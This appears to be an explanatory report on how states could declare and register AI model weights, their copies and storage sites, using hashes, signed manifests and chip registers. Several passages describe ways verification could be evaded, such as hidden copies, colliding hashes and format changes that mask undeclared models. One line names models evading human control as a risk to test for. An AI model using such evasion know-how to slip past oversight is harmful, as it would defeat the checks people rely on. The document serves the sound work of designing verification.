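# Declaring and Registering AI Model Weights, Their Copies and Storage Sites

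## What a declaration of model weights would contain

A declaration of model weights is a formal statement in which a state lists the trained AI models it holds on a given date, the number of copies of each and where it keeps them. The practice comes from arms control, where governments have exchanged lists of weapons so that each side could check the other's numbers. No treaty in force in December 2026 appears to require such a list for AI, though researchers have worked out how one might fit into an agreement. The agreement would first need to define which models it covers, for instance by the amount of computing used to train them. Weights that meet the definition are *covered weights*, and the state or international body that checks the list is the *verifier*.

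### Weights and their size

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights until the model does its job well, so they contain what it has learned. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, focused on them because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and less than half a cent to have the model process a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Those prices are more than two years old, but training a model still costs far more than using it. Someone who has the weights also needs suitable chips and the model's architecture, though it may be possible to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

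Weights are stored as ordinary files, which developers of large models usually split into pieces. The record of one upload to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, lists 62 numbered weight files for a version of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Liu, in *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*). The total size is the number of weights, or parameters, times the space each one takes, so one trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, is close to that size. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, put its files at 958.52 gigabytes.

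Bigger models do not always need proportionally bigger files. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, this is because the weights use a four-bit format, or half a byte each. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, and scaling factors and a few parts kept at higher precision make up the rest.

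Files of this size fit on a hand-sized drive. Samsung's *T5 EVO Portable SSD USB 3.2 Gen 1* describes one that holds up to 8 terabytes, enough for five copies of Kimi K3. At its top speed of 460 megabytes per second, a terabyte takes about 36 minutes to copy. In 2026 StorageReview measured a different portable drive writing at 2,863.6 megabytes per second, which would copy a terabyte in just under six minutes if the drive kept up that speed. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That seems right for a thief who has to extract the files through a monitored network connection, but much less so for an insider with physical access to the server.

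### The copies that one model leaves behind

Suppose a company trains a one-trillion-parameter model and sells access to it. Copies of the weights accumulate before training ends, because the training software periodically saves the current weights to disk so that it can resume the run after a hardware failure. Each saved state is a *checkpoint*, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model. When training ends, the company chooses one checkpoint as the master file and backs it up.

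Researchers may copy the weights to another server for their own experiments. RAND ranks security in five levels by how capable an attacker a company could withstand, and its second level still allows for "multiple untracked copies" inside the company's network for this reason. At that level, the company has to block copies that break its storage rules or search for them regularly, but it does not have to know how many copies there are.

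Putting the model into service creates more copies. Chips need the weights in memory to answer a user, and each loaded copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. A popular model therefore runs as many *inference replicas*, which are copies loaded on chips to answer requests. Their number can change with traffic. Some serve the company's own staff and others serve the public, and a customer may run the model independently on its own premises. The machines often belong to someone else. Even at its lowest security level, RAND expects a company to keep its weights mainly with standard cloud providers. A model owned by a company in one country may therefore be in a data center in another, and a treaty would have to settle which of the two states declares it.

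For a declaration, the workable definition of a *copy* is any stored or loaded set of weights from which someone could run the model, including checkpoints, backups and replicas. A *derivative* is a model made by changing another model's weights, for example by training it further on new data (fine-tuning) or by rounding the numbers to save memory (compression). Derivatives appear quickly. On August 14, less than three weeks after Willison noted the release of Kimi K3, NVIDIA (2026) published a version with the weights rounded into a format meant for its own chips.

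It can be hard to tell whether a file is a copy of a model or a derivative. A Hugging Face user, hudabey, converted Kimi K3 to another file format by rearranging bytes. *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports that the 2.72 trillion parameters in the model's "expert" layers, about 97% of the total, stayed bit-for-bit identical to Moonshot's. Anyone who runs the converted version is running Kimi K3, even though its files don't match the originals.

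Once a developer has published a model's weights, a state could usefully declare little more than that the model exists and is public, because nobody, including the developer, can count the copies. On November 5, 2026, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that anyone could deploy the company's newest flagship, and the download page, Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers all 2.8 trillion parameters. Willison found seven providers already selling access to the earlier Kimi K3 when he wrote about its release. RAND leaves published models out of its study because securing particular copies no longer achieves anything.

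### Four things a state could declare

For weights that their holder keeps private, a declaration could cover identity, number of copies, location and status.

A *hash* identifies a weight file better than a name does, because anyone can upload the same weights under a second name, and a company can release a new version under an old name. A hash is a short fixed-length value that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so two people who get the same value can be confident that they have the same file. If the declaration listed hashes, inspectors who found a weight file could calculate its hash and check whether the state had declared it.

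The declared number of copies gives verifiers a figure to compare with what they find. If inspectors find five copies where the state listed four, the state would have to explain the extra one. If the state later reports that it has deleted the model, the verifier knows how many deletions to ask about. The count matters even more when an agreement restricts what a model may do, because nobody would be monitoring the use of a copy missing from the count. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out that monitoring a model's use requires monitoring every running copy, which they consider difficult.

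A declaration would list where weights are stored so that inspectors know where to go. Any covered weights found at an unlisted site would then be a breach, and inspectors would not need to establish what they were being used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. RAND similarly recommends, for security reasons, holding all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because many other protections depend on that.

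Status means whether a model is in training, under test, in service, in storage or retired, and it determines which rules apply. For example, if a rule requires covered models to pass certain tests before wide release, the verifier can ask for the test results of a model marked "in service". A model marked "retired" that is still answering users is evidence of a false declaration.

A *registry* is a record built from declarations and maintained through later updates. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed that national governments set one up for frontier models. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The proposal's summary of the registry's contents includes model size, training compute, security standards and test results, but no hash, number of copies or storage site. That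 is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know what products exist and who is responsible for them. A treaty on weights would need something closer to the US Federal Select Agent Program, one of the paper's comparisons, which keeps a national database of organizations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Those organizations disclose which agents they handle, who has access and how they secure them, and inspectors check the answers. The twice-yearly update would also need to change, because making a new copy of the weights can take six minutes.

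### Correct and complete

Suppose a state declares three copies of a model, two at one data center and one at another. Inspectors visit both, calculate the hashes and find everything as listed. The declaration is *correct*, meaning that everything on it is as stated. But a fourth copy is on a portable drive in a ministry safe, so the declaration is not *complete*, because something that belongs on it is missing. Inspectors can test correctness by going to the places the state has named, but to test completeness they would have to search everywhere else, and no number of searches that found nothing would fully prove that the declaration was complete.

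*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states have companies declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for, including the weights, data and code involved. A verifier would check that the declarations were correct and complete. They would count as complete if there were no undeclared large clusters of AI chips and no undeclared large-scale use of known clusters. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The scheme accounts for chips partly because stored data takes up so little physical space.

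Under that scheme the drive in the safe could stay hidden for good, but the verifier would hope to notice when the state loaded its contents onto thousands of chips. How much protection this offers depends on whether a model has to run at scale to do serious harm, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge is unclear. A few machines might be enough to help one team with one weapon. A declaration of weights would cover such small holdings, which chip accounting can miss, but they are also the ones a verifier is least likely to find.

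A correct and complete declaration can still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues distinguish false declarations from honest but non-compliant ones, as when a developer lists a deployed model and hopes nobody notices that it never got the required approval. The verifier therefore has to check whether the declared activity follows the rules, as well as whether the declaration is accurate and complete.

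### Why a state might want declarations, and why it might resist

The most obvious reason for a declaration is to find out which models exist. McKernon and colleagues complain that governments have to rely on what developers choose to tell them. Governments have this problem even with companies in their own countries, and it is worse between rival states. Baker and colleagues argue that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust others to limit theirs. It is hard to see how that trust could start without some account of which models each side has.

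A second motive is to check that safety test results apply to the model in service. A company could pass a test and then deploy a different model, or the same one after further training. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test inside a protected area of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the weights there match the ones in service. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced government.

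Detecting theft is a weaker reason for requiring a declaration than it appears, because copying weights leaves the original in place and the count at the declared sites unchanged. An inventory helps indirectly. A company that has to account for every copy will probably have fewer forgotten ones, and RAND warns that a single poorly guarded copy can defeat otherwise thorough security. If stolen weights surface unaltered, their hash would also show which model they came from. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks became known because the files appeared online, but a government that stole weights would presumably keep the theft secret.

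The obvious objection to a declaration is secrecy. Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, and Baker and colleagues want any check on them to use technology that shows the verifier only the result. A list of hashes, numbers and addresses reveals far less than the weights themselves, but it could still show a rival how many unreleased models a state has and how fast it is adding new ones.

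One objection is that a list of sites is also a list of targets. Baker and colleagues consider this risk for declarations of who owns which data centers. They answer that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were, and that deterrence and physical shielding would reduce it. The precedent is reassuring about bombing but less so about theft. Nobody can copy a missile by breaking into a base's computers, but weights can be stolen that way, so the address of a weight store is useful to spies as well as bombers.

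The most practical objection may be the burden on developers. McKernon and colleagues keep the burden of their registry low by asking mainly for information that developers already have. But a company at RAND's second security level does not know how many copies of its weights it has. To find out, it would probably have to move to the centralized, restricted storage that RAND introduces at the third level, and its researchers could no longer put weights wherever they need them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far such restrictions should go. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorized access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

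## What AI laws and draft treaties ask for so far

No AI law appears to require developers to tell a government how many copies of their weights exist. The nearest attempt was a clause in a US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since then, legislators have mainly asked developers to describe how they manage risk. The most detailed draft treaty would inventory chips rather than weights.

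### What the laws require

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and the measures protecting them. The order did not explain "possession", so it was unclear whether a company could name only itself or had to name every cloud provider and customer holding a copy. The order was more exact about hardware, requiring owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

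The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also document the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and release, and give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must protect the model against attack but does not have to report where copies are kept.

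A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Its documentation form asks for evidence that a model is authentic, and gives a secure hash as an example for developers who distribute files. Its security chapter asks signatories to keep a registry of the devices and locations where they store unreleased weights. This registry stays inside the company, but it is probably the closest existing practice to the inventory a treaty would need, and it suggests that large developers could compile one.

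China's filing system is based on services. Under rules from 2022, which a 2023 regulation extended to generative AI, companies whose services could sway public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. They give their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. They have ten working days to report a change and twenty to cancel the filing after the service ends. A weights registry could use the same deadlines, which run from events rather than fixed dates. But a model used only inside a company or ministry would never trigger them, because they depend on a service.

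In the United States, AI regulation has shifted to the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats that provision almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that New York has adopted the same template and that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice. The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

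Under the Illinois act, a developer must describe its security practices but need not list what they protect. Before releasing a model, it must publish a report with the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". Without a hash of the weights, however, a reader cannot confirm that the model in service is the one described in the report.

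The act's rules on theft are also surprisingly loose. Unauthorized access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that found a foreign government had copied its best unreleased model would apparently not have to report the theft as such an incident if no one was hurt.

The yearly independent audits might reveal more. Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, which could include an internal inventory if the developer keeps one. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must also file an "ownership disclosure statement" and renew it each year, but this appears to cover who owns the company, not who has its weights.

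| Law or code | Hash | Number of copies | Location of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | No | No | No, only of large computing clusters |
| EU AI Act | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | One example of proof, for distributed files | No filing | Internal registry only |
| China's filing rules | No | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No |
| Illinois act | No | No | No |

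A national regulator can manage with this because it can usually demand a company's records later or send investigators. A foreign verifier would have only the powers the treaty gave it, so the declaration would have to include the number of copies and the addresses where they are stored. It would also have to cover the declaring government's own models. The Illinois act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising in a state law but would be a large gap in a treaty.

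### Export controls and the June 2026 order

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the US export control list, as entry 4E091. Companies would have needed a license to send these weights to much of the world. The licenses would have recorded transfers abroad but not the number of copies within the United States. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule behind the entry and would not enforce it in the meantime.

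The department later showed it could act against a model without any inventory. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System". The government only needed to know that Anthropic was offering the models, and customers could see whether Anthropic had withdrawn them. The weights presumably stayed in storage, since Anthropic restored the models within three weeks.

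An order to stop selling access to a model is therefore fairly easy to check without knowing where the copies are, but an order to delete the model or stop using it inside the company would be much harder.

### Two proposals for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) is the earlier of two closely related proposals. Under it, developers of models around or slightly above the level of GPT-4 would confidentially tell their government about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would keep the weights and data files themselves. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for everyone, including businesses and government agencies, so customers would have a reason to ask suppliers for proof of registration.

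This kind of enforcement takes regulators little effort because customers do much of the checking. But proof of registration does not show that the model behind a service is the registered one, and if a model has no outside customers, nobody will ask for the proof. This leaves out models that a developer or an army keeps for its own use, which would be among the most important for a treaty to cover.

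McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in a 2024 paper on which Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated. They kept the duty on customers and added fines based on a percentage of a developer's turnover, but ruled out licensing. To save developers work, they would also let them group models into families and update information only for the most capable members on each important measure.

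The family rule suits a regulator who wants to know how capable the models on the market are, but it would cause trouble in an inventory of weights. A compressed version of a model is usually a little less capable than the original, so its entry could go out of date first. The compressed version is also easier to hide, because it takes up less space and runs on fewer chips.

The paper's comparison with the US Food and Drug Administration's medical device database would suit weights better. Devices in the database have unique identifiers so that officials can track them throughout their life cycle. A hash could serve a similar purpose for a weight file.

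### A register of chips

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require states to keep every cluster of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

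Each state would submit a register of these clusters listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The first register would be due within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, with updates at least every 90 days after that. If the agreement entered into force on January 1, 2027, the first register would be due by May 1 and, if it was filed that day, the first update would be due by July 30.

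If the state wanted to move some of the chips on August 20, even to another building in the same country, it would have to notify the agreement's technical body at least 14 days earlier, by August 6. The body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. The state would have to keep treating a broken chip as a working one until the technical body had overseen the chip's destruction and received a certificate.

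These rules cover identity, number, location and status, which a declaration of weights would also need to cover. They work for chips because a chip can only be in one place at a time. If a company had to give 14 days' notice of every new copy of its weights, it could not load extra inference replicas to meet a sudden rise in demand. A register updated every 90 days would miss any copy that someone made and deleted between updates. A destruction certificate for one copy would not show whether other copies still existed.

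The draft would require much less for weights. A state would report training runs above 10²² operations before they began, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the computing involved. It would then supply checkpoints, including the final model, if the technical body requested them. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the training facility, which would reduce the risk of their stealing the weights. But the article on training does not set up a register of where the finished weights go.

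Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their 10²⁴ limit as of mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with published weights, so the draft would limit how much more anyone could train them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the general reason for concentrating on hardware is that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while AI chips pass through a handful of companies on their way to a data center.

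Scher and colleagues are right about published weights, but their argument is weaker for private ones, because developers can keep track of authorized copies. Their draft also relies on a judgment from August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgment should be reassessed, because developers now rely on models for a growing share of their AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, an agreement has to control use as well as training.

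### Accounting for computing instead of files

Baker and colleagues also chose chips as the resource to track, after comparing them with the other things that large-scale AI needs. The ideal resource would have few uses outside AI, so that inspectors would not have to pry into unrelated business, and would be bulky enough to find. High-end AI chips do fairly well on both counts. Electricity use is hard to hide, but electricity has countless other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little space. Baker and colleagues do not rate weights separately. Weights have hardly any use outside AI, but they are not bulky, since the file fits on a hand-sized drive.

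An article in War on the Rocks also calls computing the easiest thing to monitor, because data centers and their power sources are visible. It notes that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could leave out weights in the same way, with negotiators restricting what they can check and leaving the rest for later.

Baker and colleagues would have developers declare weights using technology meant to keep the weights secret. For example, both sides could secure a small computing cluster that lets in large amounts of information but lets out only a short answer, such as whether the model passed a test.

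These declarations explain how the chips were used, but they don't provide an inventory of stored weights. If a data center has 10,000 chips and the declared training and services account for all of their time, the verifier can be fairly confident that no large secret project ran there. But a copy of the weights stored on a disk uses no chip time, so the verifier can't detect an undeclared copy this way.

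The accounts would show a gap only once the state ran that copy at scale, so what the state could do with fewer chips matters a lot.

### What a small cluster can run

MIRI's draft sets its size limit at 16 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 1,280 gigabytes in total. Kimi K2, at about 959 gigabytes, would fit in that memory and leave roughly 320 gigabytes for answering users, but Kimi K3, at 1,560 gigabytes, would not fit.

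But the draft measures clusters by computing speed, not memory. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s would therefore stay at the limit and have about 2,256 gigabytes, enough for Kimi K3 with almost 700 to spare. Anyone willing to accept slow answers could use fewer chips by keeping part of the model in a server's ordinary memory.

The draft's limit is meant to restrict training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations. But a cluster too slow to train a powerful model can still run one that somebody else trained. Such a cluster could not serve a whole country, but it could run a model around the clock for a small team looking for weaknesses in a rival's computer networks.

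A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think it might come down to eight H100-equivalents, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Baker and colleagues point out that detection methods based on samples and estimates may also fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

Under a register that covers only chips, a hidden cluster of 16 H200s falls outside the declaration rules, and its owner could argue that nothing was wrong. Requiring states to declare covered weights as well would not make the cluster easier to find, but an undeclared copy on those chips would be a breach in itself.

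Baker and colleagues examine six kinds of verification. They think two of them, security features built into chips and devices that intercept data passing between chips, might work for small deployments. Either might confirm, for instance, that copies of a model are encrypted and that only monitored chips can decrypt them. Whistleblowers are less likely to help, because running a model on a few machines takes few people.

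The gap will probably grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. Their draft would restrict research to stop this decline, while Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can last and would use verification to gain time to develop better defenses. California's legislators also warned in SB 53 (text from Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws.

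A chip register is the better one to build first, because it can reveal large secret projects and its entries stay valid longer than those in a weights register. But it does not replace a weights register. The case for adding one is strongest for private models that could do serious damage on a small cluster.

### The free speech objection

American developers might argue that rules on weights violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could claim the same protection for publishing weights and call any approval requirement censorship. The analogy is imperfect because programmers can read source code, whereas nobody learns much from reading a trillion numbers. Researchers do, however, share weights to study them.

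A company would be more likely to challenge a duty to declare weights as compelled speech than as a ban on publishing, since it could still publish them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. The judges objected that the reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A weights declaration looks easier to defend than the published risk assessments that some states already require, because the company would be giving the government plain facts (a hash, a number and an address) in confidence. Even if the duty were written into a treaty, it would still have to comply with the Constitution, according to the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

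### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Any such treaty would need the United States and China, whose official talks on AI have barely begun. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold these talks. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement when the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* was published.

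By September 21, Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) had reported that the US and China wanted a dialogue on AI. Three days later, China's commerce ministry said they had held the first one during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two governments planned to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI. On November 11, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

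The agenda is modest, and trade officials seem to be running it. Intelligence agencies and armed forces would have to agree to any exchange of lists of unreleased models, and they have much more to lose from it than a commerce ministry does.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, goes further by examining how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. For an inventory of weights, it would be far easier to check that a site holds two copies of a file than that no other copies exist.

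Some experts would limit the official talks to technical exchange for now. A July publication from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for limited sharing of information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Experts could discuss less sensitive subjects in unofficial meetings. Each side can learn something useful this way without revealing which models it has.

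Former US officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks could also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably knows this too, and it gives both governments a reason to say little about their own models.

Technical exchange is probably as much as the talks can support at present, but it could lead to further steps. MIRI's path to a treaty starts with limited transparency, then adds secure channels between officials, advance notice of major training runs, and periodic disclosures about the capabilities and hardware of important AI systems. The two sides would also need common tests and definitions to agree on which weights to declare. But exchanging test methods gives neither side any assurance about which weights the other holds, and technical meetings could go on for years without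 anyone proposing a list of weights to declare.

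## Identifying a model by the hash of its files

If two governments agreed to exchange lists of weights, each entry would have to identify one particular model. A hash can do that in 64 characters, and some AI developers already publish hashes so that customers can check that they downloaded the released model. Hashes work very reliably for this, but they have a weakness for a registry because they identify files, and one model can be stored as many different files.

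### SHA-256

Model-signing software normally uses SHA-256, one of the algorithms in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), which the US standards agency NIST reissued in 2015 without technical changes. SHA-256 accepts any file shorter than 2⁶⁴ bits, or about 2.3 million terabytes, and returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits.

The algorithm pads the file to a multiple of 512 bits and cuts it into 512-bit blocks. It starts with a fixed value and mixes the blocks into it one at a time, in order. The value left after the last block is the hash. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same file gives the same hash in Washington and in Beijing.

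Even a tiny edit to a file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. The characters "0" and "1" differ by a single bit when a computer stores them as text. Their hashes, which begin 5feceb66 and 6b86b273, differ in 125 of 256 bits, about what one would expect from two values picked at random. Comparing a model's old and new hashes therefore can't show whether someone changed one weight in a trillion or retrained the whole model.

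NIST calls the algorithm secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files that share a hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are far more possible files than hashes, but finding one by trial and error would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years.

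The difficulty of finding a matching pair matters especially for a treaty, because the government making the declaration also chooses the files. If it could build a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash, it could show inspectors the harmless one and run the other.

An older algorithm, SHA-1, has already failed in this way. According to NIST, today's computers can create fraudulent messages with the same SHA-1 hash as the original, and the agency will stop using SHA-1 entirely by the end of 2030. A registry meant to last for decades should therefore record which algorithm produced each hash and include a procedure for changing algorithms. States would recalculate every hash with the new algorithm while they could still trust the old one. They could not do this for models they had already deleted, so the old hashes would be the only identifiers left for those models.

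### How developers hash and sign a model

A released model is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it usually contains a configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to identify the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with companies including Google and NVIDIA. Signing a model takes five steps:

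1. The software calculates a hash for each file in the folder. It can also divide very large files into 1-gigabyte pieces and hash several pieces at once.
2. It writes a *manifest*, a list that pairs each file's name and place in the folder with its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into a *canonical form*, meaning a single agreed way of writing it down, so that the same list always consists of the same bytes. It may also calculate one hash for the entire list.
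4. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this manifest.
5. The software saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file, leaving the model itself untouched.

To verify the model, a customer's software checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the manifest. The check succeeds only if everything matches, as CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is another industry group and recommends the OpenSSF format.)

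The manifest is small because each hash takes up 32 bytes. The hashes of Kimi K2's 62 weight files would come to about 2 kilobytes. Hashing the weights in 1-gigabyte pieces would produce roughly a thousand hashes, or 32 kilobytes.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why two alternatives work poorly. If developers calculate one hash for everything, they have to process the entire model again after correcting a line in the configuration file. If they sign each file separately, someone could combine signed files from different versions, and every signature would still be valid.

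Red Hat also shows how strict the check is. It signed a small IBM model, deleted the configuration file and ran the verification again. This failed with a "signature mismatch", even though the weights had not changed.

A customer wants this strictness, but in a registry it would force inspectors to investigate mismatches that had nothing to do with weights. Users can exclude files that do not affect the model's behavior, according to the software's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. A treaty could go further and base a model's identity on the weights alone. Safety tests would still require a separate hash of the configuration and tokenizer, because changing either can change the model's behavior.

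Both sides would also have to agree on the hashing settings. If one government hashes whole files and the other hashes 1-gigabyte pieces, they will get different lists of hashes from identical weights.

Hashing is fairly slow for large models because the computer has to read every byte. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. At four bytes per parameter, the model is about 6.4 gigabytes, so a terabyte would take a little over an hour at the same speed. Gan and Ghodsi made the check up to 269 times as fast by running it on graphics chips, which AI companies already use to run their models. An inspector could therefore hash a declared master file during a visit without much trouble, but hashing every copy in a large data center would take more planning.

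### What the signature adds

A hash does not identify who computed it, so a government could deny having written an unsigned list of hashes attributed to it. A signature prevents this as long as the government keeps its private key secret. It also prevents anyone from changing an entry undetected after the government has submitted the list.

CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. Early declaration would also suit a treaty, because if a state declared the hash when training ended, inspectors could later check whether the stored weights were still the ones the training run produced.

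By default, the software records every signature in a public log that nobody can edit, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). A company that watches the log can notice when someone else signs a model in its name. This default would need changing, because no government would want a public entry each time it finished a secret model. The software also works with ordinary keys and with private logs.

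Companies have begun to use these signatures. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and IBM gives customers instructions for checking its signed Granite models. Both companies released these models and want customers to recognize them. A state that declares a secret model has less reason to be helpful, so a registry has to work even when the state is looking for loopholes.

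### Harmless changes that break the match

Many routine operations change a file's hash without changing the model. The simplest is to divide the weights among files differently. If an engineer merges Kimi K2's 62 weight files into 31 larger ones, every weight stays the same, but none of the 31 new hashes appears on the old list. Even renaming a file makes verification fail, because the manifest includes file names.

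Changing the format has the same effect. Many developers release their weights in a format called safetensors. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as a header followed by the weights. The header gives the name, shape, number type and position of each *tensor*, a grid of weights that the model uses as a unit. Adding a comment to the header changes the file's hash but not the weights. Other formats arrange the same information differently, so the files of the converted Kimi K3 don't match Moonshot's.

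Compression is a more serious case because it changes the numbers, although the compressed model usually behaves much like the original. *modelDNA* (2026) compared a compressed, 4.4-gigabyte version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model with the original. The two scored 0.998 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.003 for two unrelated models of the same shape, but their hashes do not resemble each other.

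A model's file hashes can change for innocent reasons. A cloud provider may split files to suit its storage system, and an engineer may convert a model because the serving software expects another format. If a registry listed only file hashes, honest states would keep producing files that were missing from their declarations. Inspectors would get used to mismatches, which would help a dishonest state hide undeclared models.

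### What a canonical form would fix

One remedy is to hash the weights in an agreed order and layout, however the files on disk arrange them. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in October, proposed hashing a model's tensors "in canonical order". *H-CRSPV* (2026), a proposal for checking language model releases, lists more details that the rules have to settle, including the width of each number, its byte order, the order of the numbers within a tensor and the division into blocks. The rules also specify sorted labels and no unnecessary spaces for the descriptive text around the weights.

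A treaty could require software to read the weights from whatever files contain them, sort the tensors by name, write out their numbers in an agreed layout and hash the result. The 62-file and 31-file versions of Kimi K2 would then have the same canonical hash.
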